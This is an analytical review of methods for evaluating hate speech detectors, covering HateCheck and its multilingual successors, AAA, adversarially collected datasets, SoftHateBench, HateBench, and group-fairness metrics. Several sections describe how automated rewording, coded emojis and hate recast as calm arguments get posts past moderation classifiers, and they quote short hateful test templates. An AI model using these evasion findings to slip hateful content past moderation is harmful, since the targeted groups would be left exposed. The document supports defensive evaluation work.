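Eighteen of the tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs, dehumanising comparisons and hate phrased as a question. The other 11 cover non-hateful sentences that resemble hate. For example, "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word, and a detector that has only learned to associate "immigrants" with hateful posts will flag both.

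The researchers generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. For example, they wrote "I hate [group]" once and filled the gap with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators then labelled each case. For 99.4 percent of the cases, at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers dropped the other 22 cases. They also dropped all other cases from the same templates, so that every group would keep the same number. That left 3,728 cases, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 non-hateful.

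### What F1 had hidden

Röttger and colleagues tested four systems in December 2020 and January 2021, all now outdated. Two were BERT models, one fine-tuned on a Twitter dataset from Davidson and colleagues and the other on one from Founta and colleagues. The other two were Perspective, using its identity-attack score with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool.

The BERT model trained on the Davidson data had a macro F1 of 0.708 on held-out tweets. On HateCheck, it correctly classified only 12.8 percent of negated hate and 26.6 percent of counter-speech that quotes hate. The held-out set could hardly have revealed these failures. If one in 200 of its roughly 2,500 tweets negated or quoted hate, misclassifying all 12 or so would have lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

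Perspective got 89.5 percent of the hateful cases right but only 48.2 percent of the non-hateful ones. SiftNinja had the opposite problem, getting 9.0 percent of the hateful cases and 86.6 percent of the non-hateful ones right.

All the cases in a functional test have the same gold label, so a detector can pass by always giving the same answer. SiftNinja got 96.2 percent of negated hate right, by far the best result of the four, because it flagged almost nothing. It is therefore safer to read each harmless test next to a hateful one that resembles it. This table converts Röttger and colleagues' accuracy figures into the percentage of cases flagged, with the hateful test first and the harmless one second:

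| Hateful test / harmless test | BERT (Davidson data) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with swearing / harmless swearing | 82.9 / 1.0 | 100.0 / 2.0 | 1.4 / 0.0 |
| "[Group] lives do not matter" / "No [group] deserves to die" | 85.0 / 87.2 | 96.4 / 96.2 | 2.9 / 3.8 |
| Hateful slurs / reclaimed slurs | 60.4 / 60.5 | 66.0 / 71.6 | 50.0 / 81.5 |
| "[Group] are scum" / quoting such a statement to condemn it | 91.4 / 73.4 | 98.6 / 84.4 | 10.0 / 20.2 |

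Perspective separated hateful from harmless swearing almost perfectly, but on the negation tests it flagged nearly the same share of hateful and harmless cases. Perspective and SiftNinja both flagged reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, more often than hateful slurs. This comparison is rough because the two slur tests contain different mixes of words.

Even a test of one ability can hide large differences. The BERT model scored 39.5 percent on reclaimed slurs, averaged over five words. It got nearly all the cases right for two of the words and every case wrong for the other three.

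A failed test doesn't show why the model failed. The model may be unable to represent negation, or its training data may have contained too few examples of it. The two BERT models had the same architecture, yet one classified 20.6 percent of neutral statements about the groups correctly and the other 58.7 percent. Differences in training data probably explain much of that gap.

### Moving the tests into other languages

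*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extends HateCheck to ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin and Polish. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research adapted the English cases, because word-for-word translation would have made many of them unnatural or meaningless. The resulting set has 36,582 cases.

The team dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. They added spelling tests for the Arabic and Chinese scripts. Templates needed several forms of each group's name because in German, for example, both the article and the noun can change with their role in the sentence. The groups also varied by language. The Hindi suite, for example, includes lower-caste people.

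Röttger and colleagues then trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. Its macro F1 for Spanish was 0.847 on held-out tweets and 0.695 on the functional tests. The model had no labelled training data in Hindi or Mandarin. In Hindi, it scored 0.581 and got only 10 percent of negated hate right. It did best in Mandarin, but got only 43.6 percent of negated hate right. The test cases are not translations of one another, so some of the differences between languages may come from the tests.

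In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) ran GPT-3.5 on both suites. In most languages it got over 90 percent of the cases right on nearly every test of hate. But outside English, its accuracy on counter-speech that quotes hate ranged from 1.4 percent in Arabic to 31.1 percent in Spanish. It sometimes gave no label, most often in Arabic, where it left 28.1 percent of insults aimed at individuals unlabelled. Evaluators therefore have to state how they count missing answers.

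*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts chose the protected groups using each country's laws, so the Philippine and Vietnamese tests include people living with HIV, and the Thai tests include vulnerable workers. Language models drafted most of the translations, which native speakers then corrected or replaced.

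Some templates still didn't work for every group. "I'd rather die than date [group]" is a hateful remark about most groups, but not about children. Annotators checked 16,415 cases, and the researchers kept the 13,579 that sounded natural and that all three annotators labelled as intended.

They also had a language model write 19,802 more colloquial cases. For 100 cases in each language, annotators scored whether the case tested the intended ability. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.47 in Indonesian to 0.70 in Thai. If up to half the cases in a test check something else, a low result no longer identifies a particular weakness.

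Ng and colleagues tested 12 models on the human-checked cases in these four languages and on an earlier suite in Malay, Mandarin, Singlish and Tamil. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest F1 in all eight languages. These are its accuracies, in percent, on five of the tests:

| Test | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative descriptions (hateful) | 98 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
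| Implicit insults (hateful) | 88 | 85 | 91 | 87 |
| Negated hate (harmless) | 87 | 99 | 100 | 95 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate (harmless) | 14 | 32 | 15 | 17 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate (harmless) | 29 | 57 | 45 | 30 |

Unlike the systems of 2020, o3-mini had little trouble with negation, but it still did badly on counter-speech. A DeepSeek model looked much better on counter-speech in Tagalog, where it correctly classified 55 percent of the counter-speech that quoted abuse. But it missed 46 percent of the very negative descriptions, so much of its advantage came from flagging less of everything. Both models date from around January 2025, and today's leading models may do considerably better.

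### Training on the tests

One remedy for a detector that fails a functional test is to train it on similar cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth examined what a model learns from this. They took BERT models fine-tuned on the Davidson or Founta tweets and trained them further on part of HateCheck. In each run they held out either one of the 29 tests, all cases about one of the seven groups, or one of HateCheck's 11 classes of related tests.

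Accuracy rose significantly on held-out tests and even more on held-out groups. The larger gain is unsurprising, because the models had already seen the same templates with other groups filled in. When the researchers held out a whole class of tests, such as both negation tests, accuracy didn't change significantly. The models had mostly learned to handle new cases that closely resembled their training cases.

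They also got worse at classifying ordinary tweets, and macro F1 fell significantly on both datasets. In one harmless tweet, a user asked for a scholarship, with a space between every letter. The extra training reduced the probability that one model gave to "non-hateful" for this tweet from 98.5 percent to 1.4 percent. The model had apparently learned to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate, since HateCheck tests hate written with spaces between letters but not harmless text written that way.

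Ng and colleagues did the reverse, fine-tuning open models on labelled social media posts before testing them on the suites. The F1 score of Google's Gemma rose from 0.74 to 0.86 in Singlish but fell from 0.77 to 0.65 in Mandarin. Counter-speech results improved in several languages but stayed below 50 percent for many models. The researchers suspect that the training posts contained plenty of open hate and too little counter-speech.

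HateCheck's cases are public, so they may have entered the training data of today's language models, which would make high scores less trustworthy. Luz de Araujo and Roth's results suggest that filling the old templates with new groups would be a weak check for this, because what a model learns from a template carries over easily to other groups. New templates would be more informative, and tests of abilities that HateCheck doesn't cover would be better still.

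### The total depends on the mix

As on any test set, overall accuracy depends on the share of hateful cases. For Perspective in 2020 it was

0.688 × 89.5 + 0.312 × 48.2 = 76.6 percent

SiftNinja scored 33.2 percent on HateCheck. Such scores depend on the share of hateful cases in the suite, which is 68.8 percent only because of how many tests and templates its makers wrote. If the share were 25 percent and each system kept the same accuracy on each class, Perspective would score 58.5 percent and SiftNinja 67.2 percent, reversing their order. A program that flagged everything would score 68.8 percent on the real suite, ahead of both BERT models.

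Templates also make the results look more precise than they are. A test with 140 cases may use only 20 templates, each filled with seven groups. Suppose a detector gets 85 percent right. With 140 independent cases, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. If the detector always treats the seven versions of a sentence alike, there are only 20 independent results, and the margin is about 16 points. Some tests are far smaller. On the Vietnamese test of abuse against non-protected groups, such as professions, each of the 12 models scored either 0 or 100 percent, so very few cases can have passed validation.

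The gold labels also depend on how HateCheck defines hate speech. Because capitalists are not a protected group, "Death to all capitalists" counts as non-hateful, although many platforms would remove it as a threat. A detector built for a broader policy would lose points for correctly flagging it under that policy. *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection* (Kim, 2025) relabelled HateCheck and an extension of it as hateful, offensive or clean, correcting errors in the process, and then tested a close relative of BERT trained on the Davidson tweets. The model mainly confused hateful posts with offensive ones on held-out tweets, but it often mistook hateful cases for clean ones on the relabelled suite, probably because it relied on overtly abusive words.

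### What is left when models score above 0.95

By 2023, GPT-3.5 scored close to the maximum on hateful English cases. Das and colleagues report F1 scores of 99.7 for hateful cases and 78.6 for non-hateful ones. These match the percentages of cases the model got right in each class, so they appear to be accuracies rather than F1 scores. The results on each test give an F1 of about 0.95 for the hateful class and an overall accuracy of 93 percent.

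| GPT-3.5's errors on HateCheck | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All hateful tests | 2,563 | 7 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | 102 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 141 | 57 |
| Insults aimed at individuals | 65 | 27 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 20 |
| Other harmless tests | 705 | 43 |

A detector could therefore have an F1 of 0.95 and still get most quoted counter-speech wrong. It could even fail all 173 of those cases, get everything else right and have an F1 of 0.97. The NGO workers had warned about detectors mistaking counter-speech for hate, which on a platform would penalise people for objecting to hate.

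Small differences between high totals are hard to interpret too. One percentage point of accuracy is 37 cases, which could come from five or six templates. HateCheck's total no longer ranks strong models reliably, but the individual tests can still reveal a specific failure. They are easy to rerun when a developer rewrites a prompt, changes the policy or switches to a smaller model. Researchers also still use the cases for other purposes. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), for example, used them to compare how each of four recent language models answered when only the group named in a sentence changed.

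Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one because, as Röttger and colleagues caution, a good result shows only the absence of one particular weakness. The test cases average nine words, and the researchers minimized overlap between tests, so a slur and a swearword rarely appear in the same case. A model that correctly classifies "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" may still fail when someone quotes a long hateful post and objects with a single sarcastic word, or puts the objection in a separate reply.

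## Measuring robustness to rewording

A detector that catches an insult may miss it once someone misspells or rephrases it. It may also flag the insult when someone quotes it to object to it. To test for both problems, evaluators alter a post in a controlled way and check whether the detector's answer is still right. Most of these rewording tests start from posts in an existing dataset, unlike functional tests, which use cases written from scratch.

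### Edits that should and shouldn't change the answer

Some edits to a post don't change its gold label. A threat is still a threat if it is misspelt, and usually also if it is paraphrased or a group's name is replaced with a coded term. HateCheck's spelling tests use edits that preserve the label in this way. Other edits change the label. For example, a post that quotes an abusive post and condemns it is harmless, even though it contains every word of the original.

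A detector that classified the original post correctly can therefore go wrong in two ways, for which *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) uses the terms "fickle" and "obstinate":

| | Detector's answer stays the same | Detector's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label stays the same | Right | Wrong (fickle) |
| Gold label changes | Wrong (obstinate) | Right |

Making a detector less sensitive to edits that don't affect the correct label can make it more likely to miss edits that do. In the extreme case, a program that flags everything catches abuse however it is misspelled, but it also flags every quotation. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that defences against the first fault worsened the second in less extreme cases too. Some models were proven to give the same answer after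 any sufficiently small change to the input, but the researchers found changes within that range that altered the correct answer, according to human labellers. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) cites similar findings for text. An evaluation that uses only edits that preserve the correct label may therefore favour a detector that ignores differences that matter.

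### Three ways to count the damage

For abusive posts that stay abusive, researchers mostly report one of three measures:

recall after rewording = reworded posts caught / all reworded posts

relative drop = (recall before − recall after) / recall before

attack success rate = posts caught before but missed after / posts caught before

The word "attack" comes from security research, where the person doing the rewording is trying to get past the system. Suppose two detectors face the same 1,000 abusive posts, and neither catches a reworded post whose original it had missed:

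| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before rewording | 900 | 600 |
| Caught after rewording | 630 | 540 |
| Recall after rewording | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Relative drop | 30% | 10% |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 10% |

B looks three times as robust as A by attack success rate, but A still catches 90 more posts after rewording. B's rate may be low because it originally caught only the most blatant posts, which are probably the hardest to disguise. One remedy is to calculate the rate on posts that both detectors caught, though this leaves out the subtler posts that only the better detector found.

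The last two measures are equal here only because rewording never led a detector to catch a post it had missed before. If rewording had made B miss 90 of the 600 posts it originally caught but catch 30 it had originally missed, it would still have caught 540. The relative drop would still be 10 percent, but the attack success rate would be 15 percent.

The attack success rate also depends on how many reworded versions of each post a test tries. If a detector misses one version in ten, and a test tries ten versions of each post and counts a success when any of them gets through, the attack success rate would be 65 percent, assuming the misses are independent. Results from tests that try one version per post are therefore not comparable with results from tests that try several.

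All three measures also ignore harmless posts, so a detector can improve on them by flagging more of everything.

### AAA: hard cases made from a detector's own dataset

Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2021), in *AAA*, designed an evaluation that penalises both fickleness and obstinacy. The name stands for Adversarial Attacks against Abuse. Their software takes the dataset on which a developer trained and tested a detector and alters the test posts in four ways:

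| Edit | Gold label before | Gold label after | Approved by human checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the post inside a sentence that reports or condemns it | Abusive | Harmless | 99.4% of the sentence templates |
| Put an abusive post in front of it | Harmless | Abusive | 94% |
| Add a few words typical of harmless posts | Abusive | Abusive | 100% |
| Add a few words typical of abusive posts | Harmless | Harmless | 87% |

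The 317 quoting templates come from real tweets. Annotators kept a template only if the writer clearly didn't agree with the quotation, whatever it said. A fourth annotator checked the final list. For each of the other edits, three annotators reviewed 100 examples, and the table gives the share that all three approved. The last edit had the lowest share because a list for filtering out insulting words had missed one slur, so the software added it to some harmless posts and made them abusive.

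The AAA score is the geometric mean of the percentages that the detector gets right on the four tests:

AAA = (quoted × combined × abusive with added words × harmless with added words)^(1/4)

The AAA score is the geometric mean of a model's results on four tests, so it falls below the ordinary average when the results are uneven, and a zero on any test makes it zero. One BERT model scored 4.1, 96.9, 95.6 and 41.5 percent, which gives an ordinary average of 59.5 but an AAA score of 35.5.

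Calabrese and colleagues tested three models on each of two Twitter datasets, one by Waseem and colleagues and one by Davidson and colleagues. One model was a simple classifier based on word counts, and another was an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. The third was a BERT trained to rely less on the names of groups, called "adjusted BERT" here. The ordinary scores are F1 pooled over both classes, which is the same as accuracy. All figures are percentages:

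| Dataset and model | Ordinary test posts | Quoted abuse | Abusive post put in front | Abuse with added words | Harmless with added words | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem, word counts | 82.2 | 51.9 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 46.5 |
| Waseem, BERT | 84.4 | 35.2 | 61.9 | 51.3 | 60.3 | 50.9 |
| Waseem, adjusted BERT | 82.2 | 19.6 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 40.0 | 45.5 |
| Davidson, word counts | 91.8 | 9.7 | 79.1 | 54.0 | 51.8 | 38.2 |
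| Davidson, BERT | 95.8 | 4.1 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 41.5 | 35.5 |
| Davidson, adjusted BERT | 94.4 | 1.2 | 99.3 | 97.9 | 26.9 | 23.7 |

Calabrese and colleagues give 50 as the score of a random classifier, which is true if it flags half of all posts. A classifier that flags a share p of posts at random scores 100√(p(1 − p)). If p matches the share of abuse in the dataset, it scores 46.5 on the Waseem data and 37.4 on the Davidson data. Several of the models scored about the same. Their strong results on ordinary posts show that they had learned something, but the edits made the cues they had learned misleading.

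The word-count model's top score on quoted abuse from the Waseem data is misleading, because the model flagged only 54.5 percent of the same posts before the software quoted them. It flagged 48.1 percent afterwards, so adding quotation marks and a condemnation lowered its rate by only six points. BERT's rate fell by four points, from 69.0 to 64.8 percent. As Calabrese and colleagues point out, many of the word-count model's right answers combine two mistakes: it failed to detect the abuse and then failed to detect the quotation. A better measure for edits that change the correct label is the share of pairs in which the detector classifies both the original and the edited post correctly. For BERT, the published totals show only that this share is between 4 and 35 percent.

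The same three Waseem models got more than 90 percent right on HateCheck's test of quoted hate. Calabrese and colleagues take this as evidence that a fixed test can miss weaknesses specific to one dataset. But they don't report how many of HateCheck's hateful cases the models caught. Models trained on Waseem's tweets may have scored well simply because they flagged little of HateCheck.

Adjusted BERT also shows that a targeted fix for one weakness can worsen another. When the added words were only group names, it got 56.9 percent of the harmless Waseem posts right, compared with 50.0 percent for ordinary BERT. When they could be any words typical of abuse, it got only 40.0 percent right, compared with 60.3 percent for ordinary BERT, apparently because it had come to depend more on words other than group names.

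The added words come from each detector's own training data, so AAA scores are comparable only between detectors trained on the same dataset. The method doesn't suit a commercial service or a language model whose training data is secret. The quoting test also assumes that the policy allows quoting abuse to condemn it. The gold label would be wrong under a policy that bans certain words in every context.

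### Datasets built by people trying to fool a model

Software like AAA applies the same few edits to every post, while people can look for weaknesses that nobody has listed. In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), 20 trained annotators looked for such weaknesses over four rounds. They entered posts on a website and saw at once whether the current model had classified them correctly. After each round, the researchers retrained the model with the new posts and put it back on the website. The first model was trained on 11 older datasets with about 469,000 entries in total. The finished dataset has 41,255 entries, 54 percent of them hateful.

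| Round | What the annotators wrote | Entries that fooled the current model | Agreement on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything they could invent | 54.7% | not reported |
| 2 | Posts aimed at known weaknesses | 34.3% | 0.82 |
| 3 | Posts inspired by real hate found online | 27.8% | 0.55 |
| 4 | The same, for one assigned group, plus difficult harmless posts | 27.7% | 0.52 |

From round 2 on, half the entries were minimal edits that reversed the label of another entry, for instance by changing the target of a complaint from Black people to the local council. The annotators wrote these edits without seeing the model's answers. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

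The error rate fell by half, but this drop doesn't measure the model's improvement alone, because the annotators also became more skilled and the instructions changed. Testing all the models on the same posts gives a fairer comparison. On the test posts from round 4, the models used in the four rounds had macro F1 scores of 0.61, 0.61, 0.75 and 0.76. Retraining on the invented posts from round 1 therefore brought no improvement on these more realistic posts, whereas adding the entries from round 2 helped a great deal.

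Scores on a round's own test set also need careful interpretation. On the test posts from round 1, the first model's macro F1 was only 0.45, and the next model's was 0.90. The annotators had written those posts to exploit the first model's weaknesses, so the set was harder for that model than for any other. A new model that scores higher on such a set than the model it was written to fool may just have different weaknesses.

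Vidgen and colleagues also found that the posts partly reflected the annotators' individual quirks. Some annotators reused one sentence with different groups filled in to raise their success rate, until the researchers banned the practice. The model performed substantially worse on test posts by people whose writing it had never seen, so the team took about half of each test set from annotators who had written none of the training posts.

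Agreement fell as the content became more realistic, so some of the posts counted as model errors in rounds 3 and 4 may be ones on which reasonable people differ. Agreement fell partly because the hateful posts became subtler. Implicit hostility rose from 15 percent of hateful posts in round 2 to 29 percent in round 4. Across all the rounds that recorded the type of hate, the models misclassified 46 percent of posts with implicit hostility and 18 percent of threats.

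The final model classified 95 percent of HateCheck cases correctly, up from 60 percent for the first model. HateCheck isn't a fully independent test here, because the instructions for round 2 drew on many of the same weaknesses that it tests.

### Hostility phrased as reasoned argument

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) focused on implicit hostility in *SoftHateBench*. They took 4,745 hateful posts from existing datasets and used a language model to restate each post's position as a calm argument about safety, tradition or some other shared value. Each argument has three versions, each less direct than the last. They tested 12 detectors, including older classifiers, small safety models and general language models such as GPT-5 mini. They measured recall, which they call "hate success rate".

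| Version | Mean recall | Posts that annotators judged valid | Highest possible mean recall on valid posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hateful post | 76.8% | not checked | – |
| Calm argument that names the group | 43.5% | 85% | 51% |
| Same argument, group mentioned indirectly | 32.9% | 76% | 43% |
| Social media post with veiled hostility | 21.2% | 64% | 33% |

The third column comes from a check of 500 examples of each version. Annotators judged, among other things, whether a reader could still infer a hostile position from the text. They found that a reader could not in 36 percent of the least direct examples, and a detector is right not to flag those posts. The last column gives recall under the assumption most favourable to the detectors, that they flagged none of the invalid posts. Even then, mean recall falls by more than half between the original posts and the least direct version.

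Su and colleagues' selection of posts makes the fall look larger. They began with about 35,000 hateful posts and kept the 16,426 that more than seven of 11 detectors flagged. Several of those detectors were also among the 12 tested, so the original posts were bound to be easy for them. Su and colleagues also used two other detectors to remove rewritten arguments that looked openly hateful. The fall would have started from a lower point with a random sample of hateful posts, and would probably have ended at a higher one without the screening.

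Sometimes the rewriting also changed what the post said. In one original, the writer imagines burning a Muslim woman's headscarf. The calm version says that public institutions often ban religious clothing and that several secular states have rejected the headscarf. This removes the threat and leaves text that could appear in a newspaper article about French schools. Su and colleagues describe such arguments as compliant with platform policies on the surface. A detector that passes them may be applying its policy correctly, and passing them is an error only if the policy covers arguments for exclusion as well as insults and threats.

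The main test contains no harmless posts, so a program that flagged everything would score 100 percent. Su and colleagues also built a small set that pairs each hostile argument with a non-hostile one of the same structure. GPT-5 mini classified 73 percent of these posts correctly, compared with 95 percent on HateCheck. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b classified 55 percent correctly, little better than guessing. Human annotators matched the intended labels 86 percent of the time. These results are stronger evidence of a weakness than the fall in recall, because a model could not improve them just by flagging more posts.

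In another experiment, Su and colleagues gave three models the unstated premise behind each argument. For the least direct version, the recall of a small Qwen model rose from 23 to 92 percent. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to work out what the argument implies. A simpler explanation is that the premise may say outright that a group harms the community, which leaves nothing subtle to detect. Running the same experiment on the non-hostile arguments would help separate the two explanations.

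### Hate written by language models

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors trained on human writing can handle machine-written text. They prompted six language models to write about 34 groups and labelled the results by hand, which gave them 7,838 posts, 3,641 of them hateful. The best of the eight detectors they tested had a macro F1 of 0.86 on these posts. Most detectors did better on them than on a comparison set written by people.

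Perspective's macro F1 was 0.88 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.62 on text from GPT-4, and the whole drop came from harmless posts wrongly flagged as hateful. Perspective classified 82 percent of GPT-3.5's harmless posts correctly but only 46 percent of GPT-4's, because GPT-4's friendly posts often contained swearing. Combining those percentages with the number of posts and the macro F1 gives a recall of about 94 percent on GPT-3.5's hateful posts and 98 percent on GPT-4's. Shen and colleagues' conclusion that detectors struggle to identify hate from more capable language models, the finding that attracted most attention, therefore doesn't seem to hold for Perspective. A platform that looked only at the F1 scores might lower its threshold to catch more machine-written hate, which would flag even more harmless posts.

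Shen and colleagues also measured attack success rates on 120 hateful posts that the detectors had caught. The most effective automated rewording got about 97 percent of these posts past each of three leading detectors. But some reworded posts were no longer hateful, or no longer about the same group. Annotators checked a small sample of the automatic paraphrases that got past Perspective and judged only 35 percent to be as hateful as the originals. Counting only such paraphrases as successes would cut the success rate from 82 to about 29 percent. An attack success rate can thus be almost three times too high if no one checks whether the rewording kept the meaning.

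Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) re-ran the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. On the original machine-written posts, most of the detectors' scores were close to the published ones. Perspective, for example, had an F1 of 0.819 instead of 0.821. On human-written posts, the scores were mostly at least 0.1 lower than the original ones. The original paper had not stated its thresholds, so the team reconstructed them from the published data, and for some detectors a small change in threshold made a large difference.

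The attack results depended on which 120 posts the researchers used. Shen and colleagues had selected posts with one threshold for OpenAI's moderation model and run the attack with a higher one. Six of the 120 posts therefore counted as harmless before any rewording, and an attack success rate by definition excludes such posts. When Becker and colleagues drew a new sample with consistent thresholds, success rates were 0.06 lower on average. They attribute this mainly to bias in the original sample. Chance may also have contributed, since a success rate of 0.85 measured on 120 posts has a margin of error of about 0.06.

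OpenAI's newer moderation model was only slightly more robust than the one it replaced, with success rates for rewording about 0.05 lower on average. Both models were tested on the same posts, so this comparison is more reliable than one between different samples.

Becker and colleagues also generated new text with nine language models and labelled most of it with another language model. GPT-4, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b produced no hateful posts in response to the old prompts. The researchers report that detectors do worse on text from newer models such as these. But because these three models produced no hateful posts, any error on their text must be a non-hateful post flagged as hateful, and recall is undefined.

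### Coded language on a real platform

Software generated most of the edits described so far. People who use coded language often rely on the surrounding conversation, which most test sets leave out. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes two such cases in its February 2026 decision, *Emojis Targeting Black People*.

Both posts date from May 2025 and use monkey emojis to refer to Black people. In Brazil, a Facebook user posted a film scene in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labelled the characters as two Spanish football clubs and referred to boys becoming prominent in Brazilian football. The caption was a single emoji. In Ireland, someone used the emojis in a comment under an Instagram video that condemned a racist incident. Meta's automated systems flagged both posts as possible violations. The classifier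 then classified the Brazilian post as within the rules, and it took no action on the Irish comment because it failed to identify the language as English.

Human reviewers left both posts up on appeal, and Meta removed them only after the Board chose the cases. Human reviewers, like software, can thus miss coded language. In the Brazilian case, a routing fault also sent the post to an initial reviewer who didn't know Portuguese.

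A rule against the monkey emoji would not have solved the problem. The Oversight Board searched for popular public posts containing it and found that most showed actual monkeys, jokes or pranks. When the discussion was about Black people, some users meant the emoji as a racist insult, others were describing or condemning racism, and some appeared to be Black users joking about themselves. Tests should therefore check both whether a detector recognises abuse when the emoji replaces a word and whether it avoids flagging posts that use the emoji to object to racism.

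*Hatemoji* (2021) provides 3,930 test cases of this sort, covering seven abilities. It also includes training data that people wrote to fool a model, as in Vidgen's project. Models trained on this data became much better at detecting hate expressed with emojis and remained good at detecting hate in plain text. But a text-only test could not have reproduced the Brazilian case, whose meaning depended on the video. It also would not have revealed the Irish failure if the evaluators had told the system which language to expect. To catch failures like the Irish one, a platform has to send test posts through its whole system and count a post that gets no answer as a miss.

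Two cases can't show how often Meta's systems miss coded abuse, especially as the Board picked them to examine this issue. Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritize explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. Some misses therefore result from a deliberate choice, and judging that choice requires also counting the harmless posts that a stricter system would remove.

### Keeping a test current

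Coded terms change, partly because people drop them once moderators recognize them. Shen and colleagues expect a fixed benchmark to miss new slurs and expressions. The Board recommended that Meta regularly audit its training data and add examples of new hateful uses of emojis. A public test can also become less useful when developers train on it, as the experiments with HateCheck showed.

The systems under test change as well. When Becker and colleagues sent the original prompts to GPT-3.5, it produced 455 hateful posts instead of 1,079. OpenAI had retired the moderation model from the first study, and nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective results after that service closes at the end of 2026.

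Replacing old posts with new ones keeps a test relevant, but scores from different years can no longer be compared. Vidgen and colleagues avoided this by keeping a separate test set from each round and scoring every model on all of them. A platform could do the same with yearly sets. If a detector's recall holds steady on the old posts but is lower on the new ones, the language has probably changed. If recall falls on the old posts too, the cause is more likely a change to the detector or its threshold.

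## Unequal errors across the groups that posts are about

A rewording test can also change which group a post names. "I hate immigrants" and "I hate women" are equally hateful under most policies, yet a detector may catch one and miss the other. Such differences barely affect the average score on a whole test set, especially if few of its posts are about that group.

Unequal errors can cause two kinds of harm. When a detector flags harmless posts that mention a group, it makes the group harder for anyone to discuss, including its own members. Missed abuse leaves the members of the targeted group exposed to it. Lowering the threshold for flagging a post reduces missed abuse but flags more harmless posts, so an evaluation has to report the two kinds of error separately.

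Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw studied the first harm in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). Early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. Since about one comment in ten was toxic, more than half of the comments containing the word must have been toxic, and the classifiers had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

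Who suffers from such a bias depends on how a site uses the scores. If the site removes high-scoring comments, the bias harms people who write "gay". But if moderators read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones straight away, these people's comments appear sooner and everyone else's appear later. If the site publishes all approved comments in one batch, the bias may affect nobody.

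### Gaps in error rates

Dixon and colleagues measured bias by comparing the error rates for each group with the overall rates:

false-positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

false-negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates on the whole test set, and FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates on posts containing the identity term t. The sums run over all the terms. If the overall false-positive rate is 6 percent and the rates for three terms are 10, 5 and 3 percent, the first measure is 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 percentage points.

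To calculate these gaps, the researchers generated 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything". They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to contain the terms that had appeared too often in toxic comments. Average AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on the template sentences and went from 0.960 to 0.959 on ordinary comments, so testing only on ordinary comments would have given no reason to prefer the new version.

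The two sums are flawed because they grow with the number of groups, as Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) point out in their comparison of fairness measures, *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*. If every group's rate is two points from the overall rate, seven groups give a total of 14 points and fifty groups give 100. Dividing by the number of groups fixes this, but only the separate rates show which groups differ from the overall rate and in which direction.

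### Comparing scores instead of decisions

Error rates describe one threshold, but sites using the same scoring service may choose different ones. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore proposed measures based on the scores themselves. They compare posts about a group (the "subgroup") with all other posts (the "background"). Suppose a detector gives eight posts these scores:

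| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about the group | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9 |
| Other posts | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.8 |

All the measures below are AUCs, so each is a share of correctly ordered pairs, but they pair different posts:

| Measure | Toxic posts | Harmless posts | Correctly ordered pairs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | All | All | 15 of 16 | 0.94 |
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
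| BPSN AUC | Other | About the group | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| BNSP AUC | About the group | Other | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where positive means toxic. A low value means that harmless posts about the group often score higher than toxic posts about other things, which tends to cause false flags. BNSP compares toxic posts about the group with harmless posts about other things, and a low value points to missed abuse.

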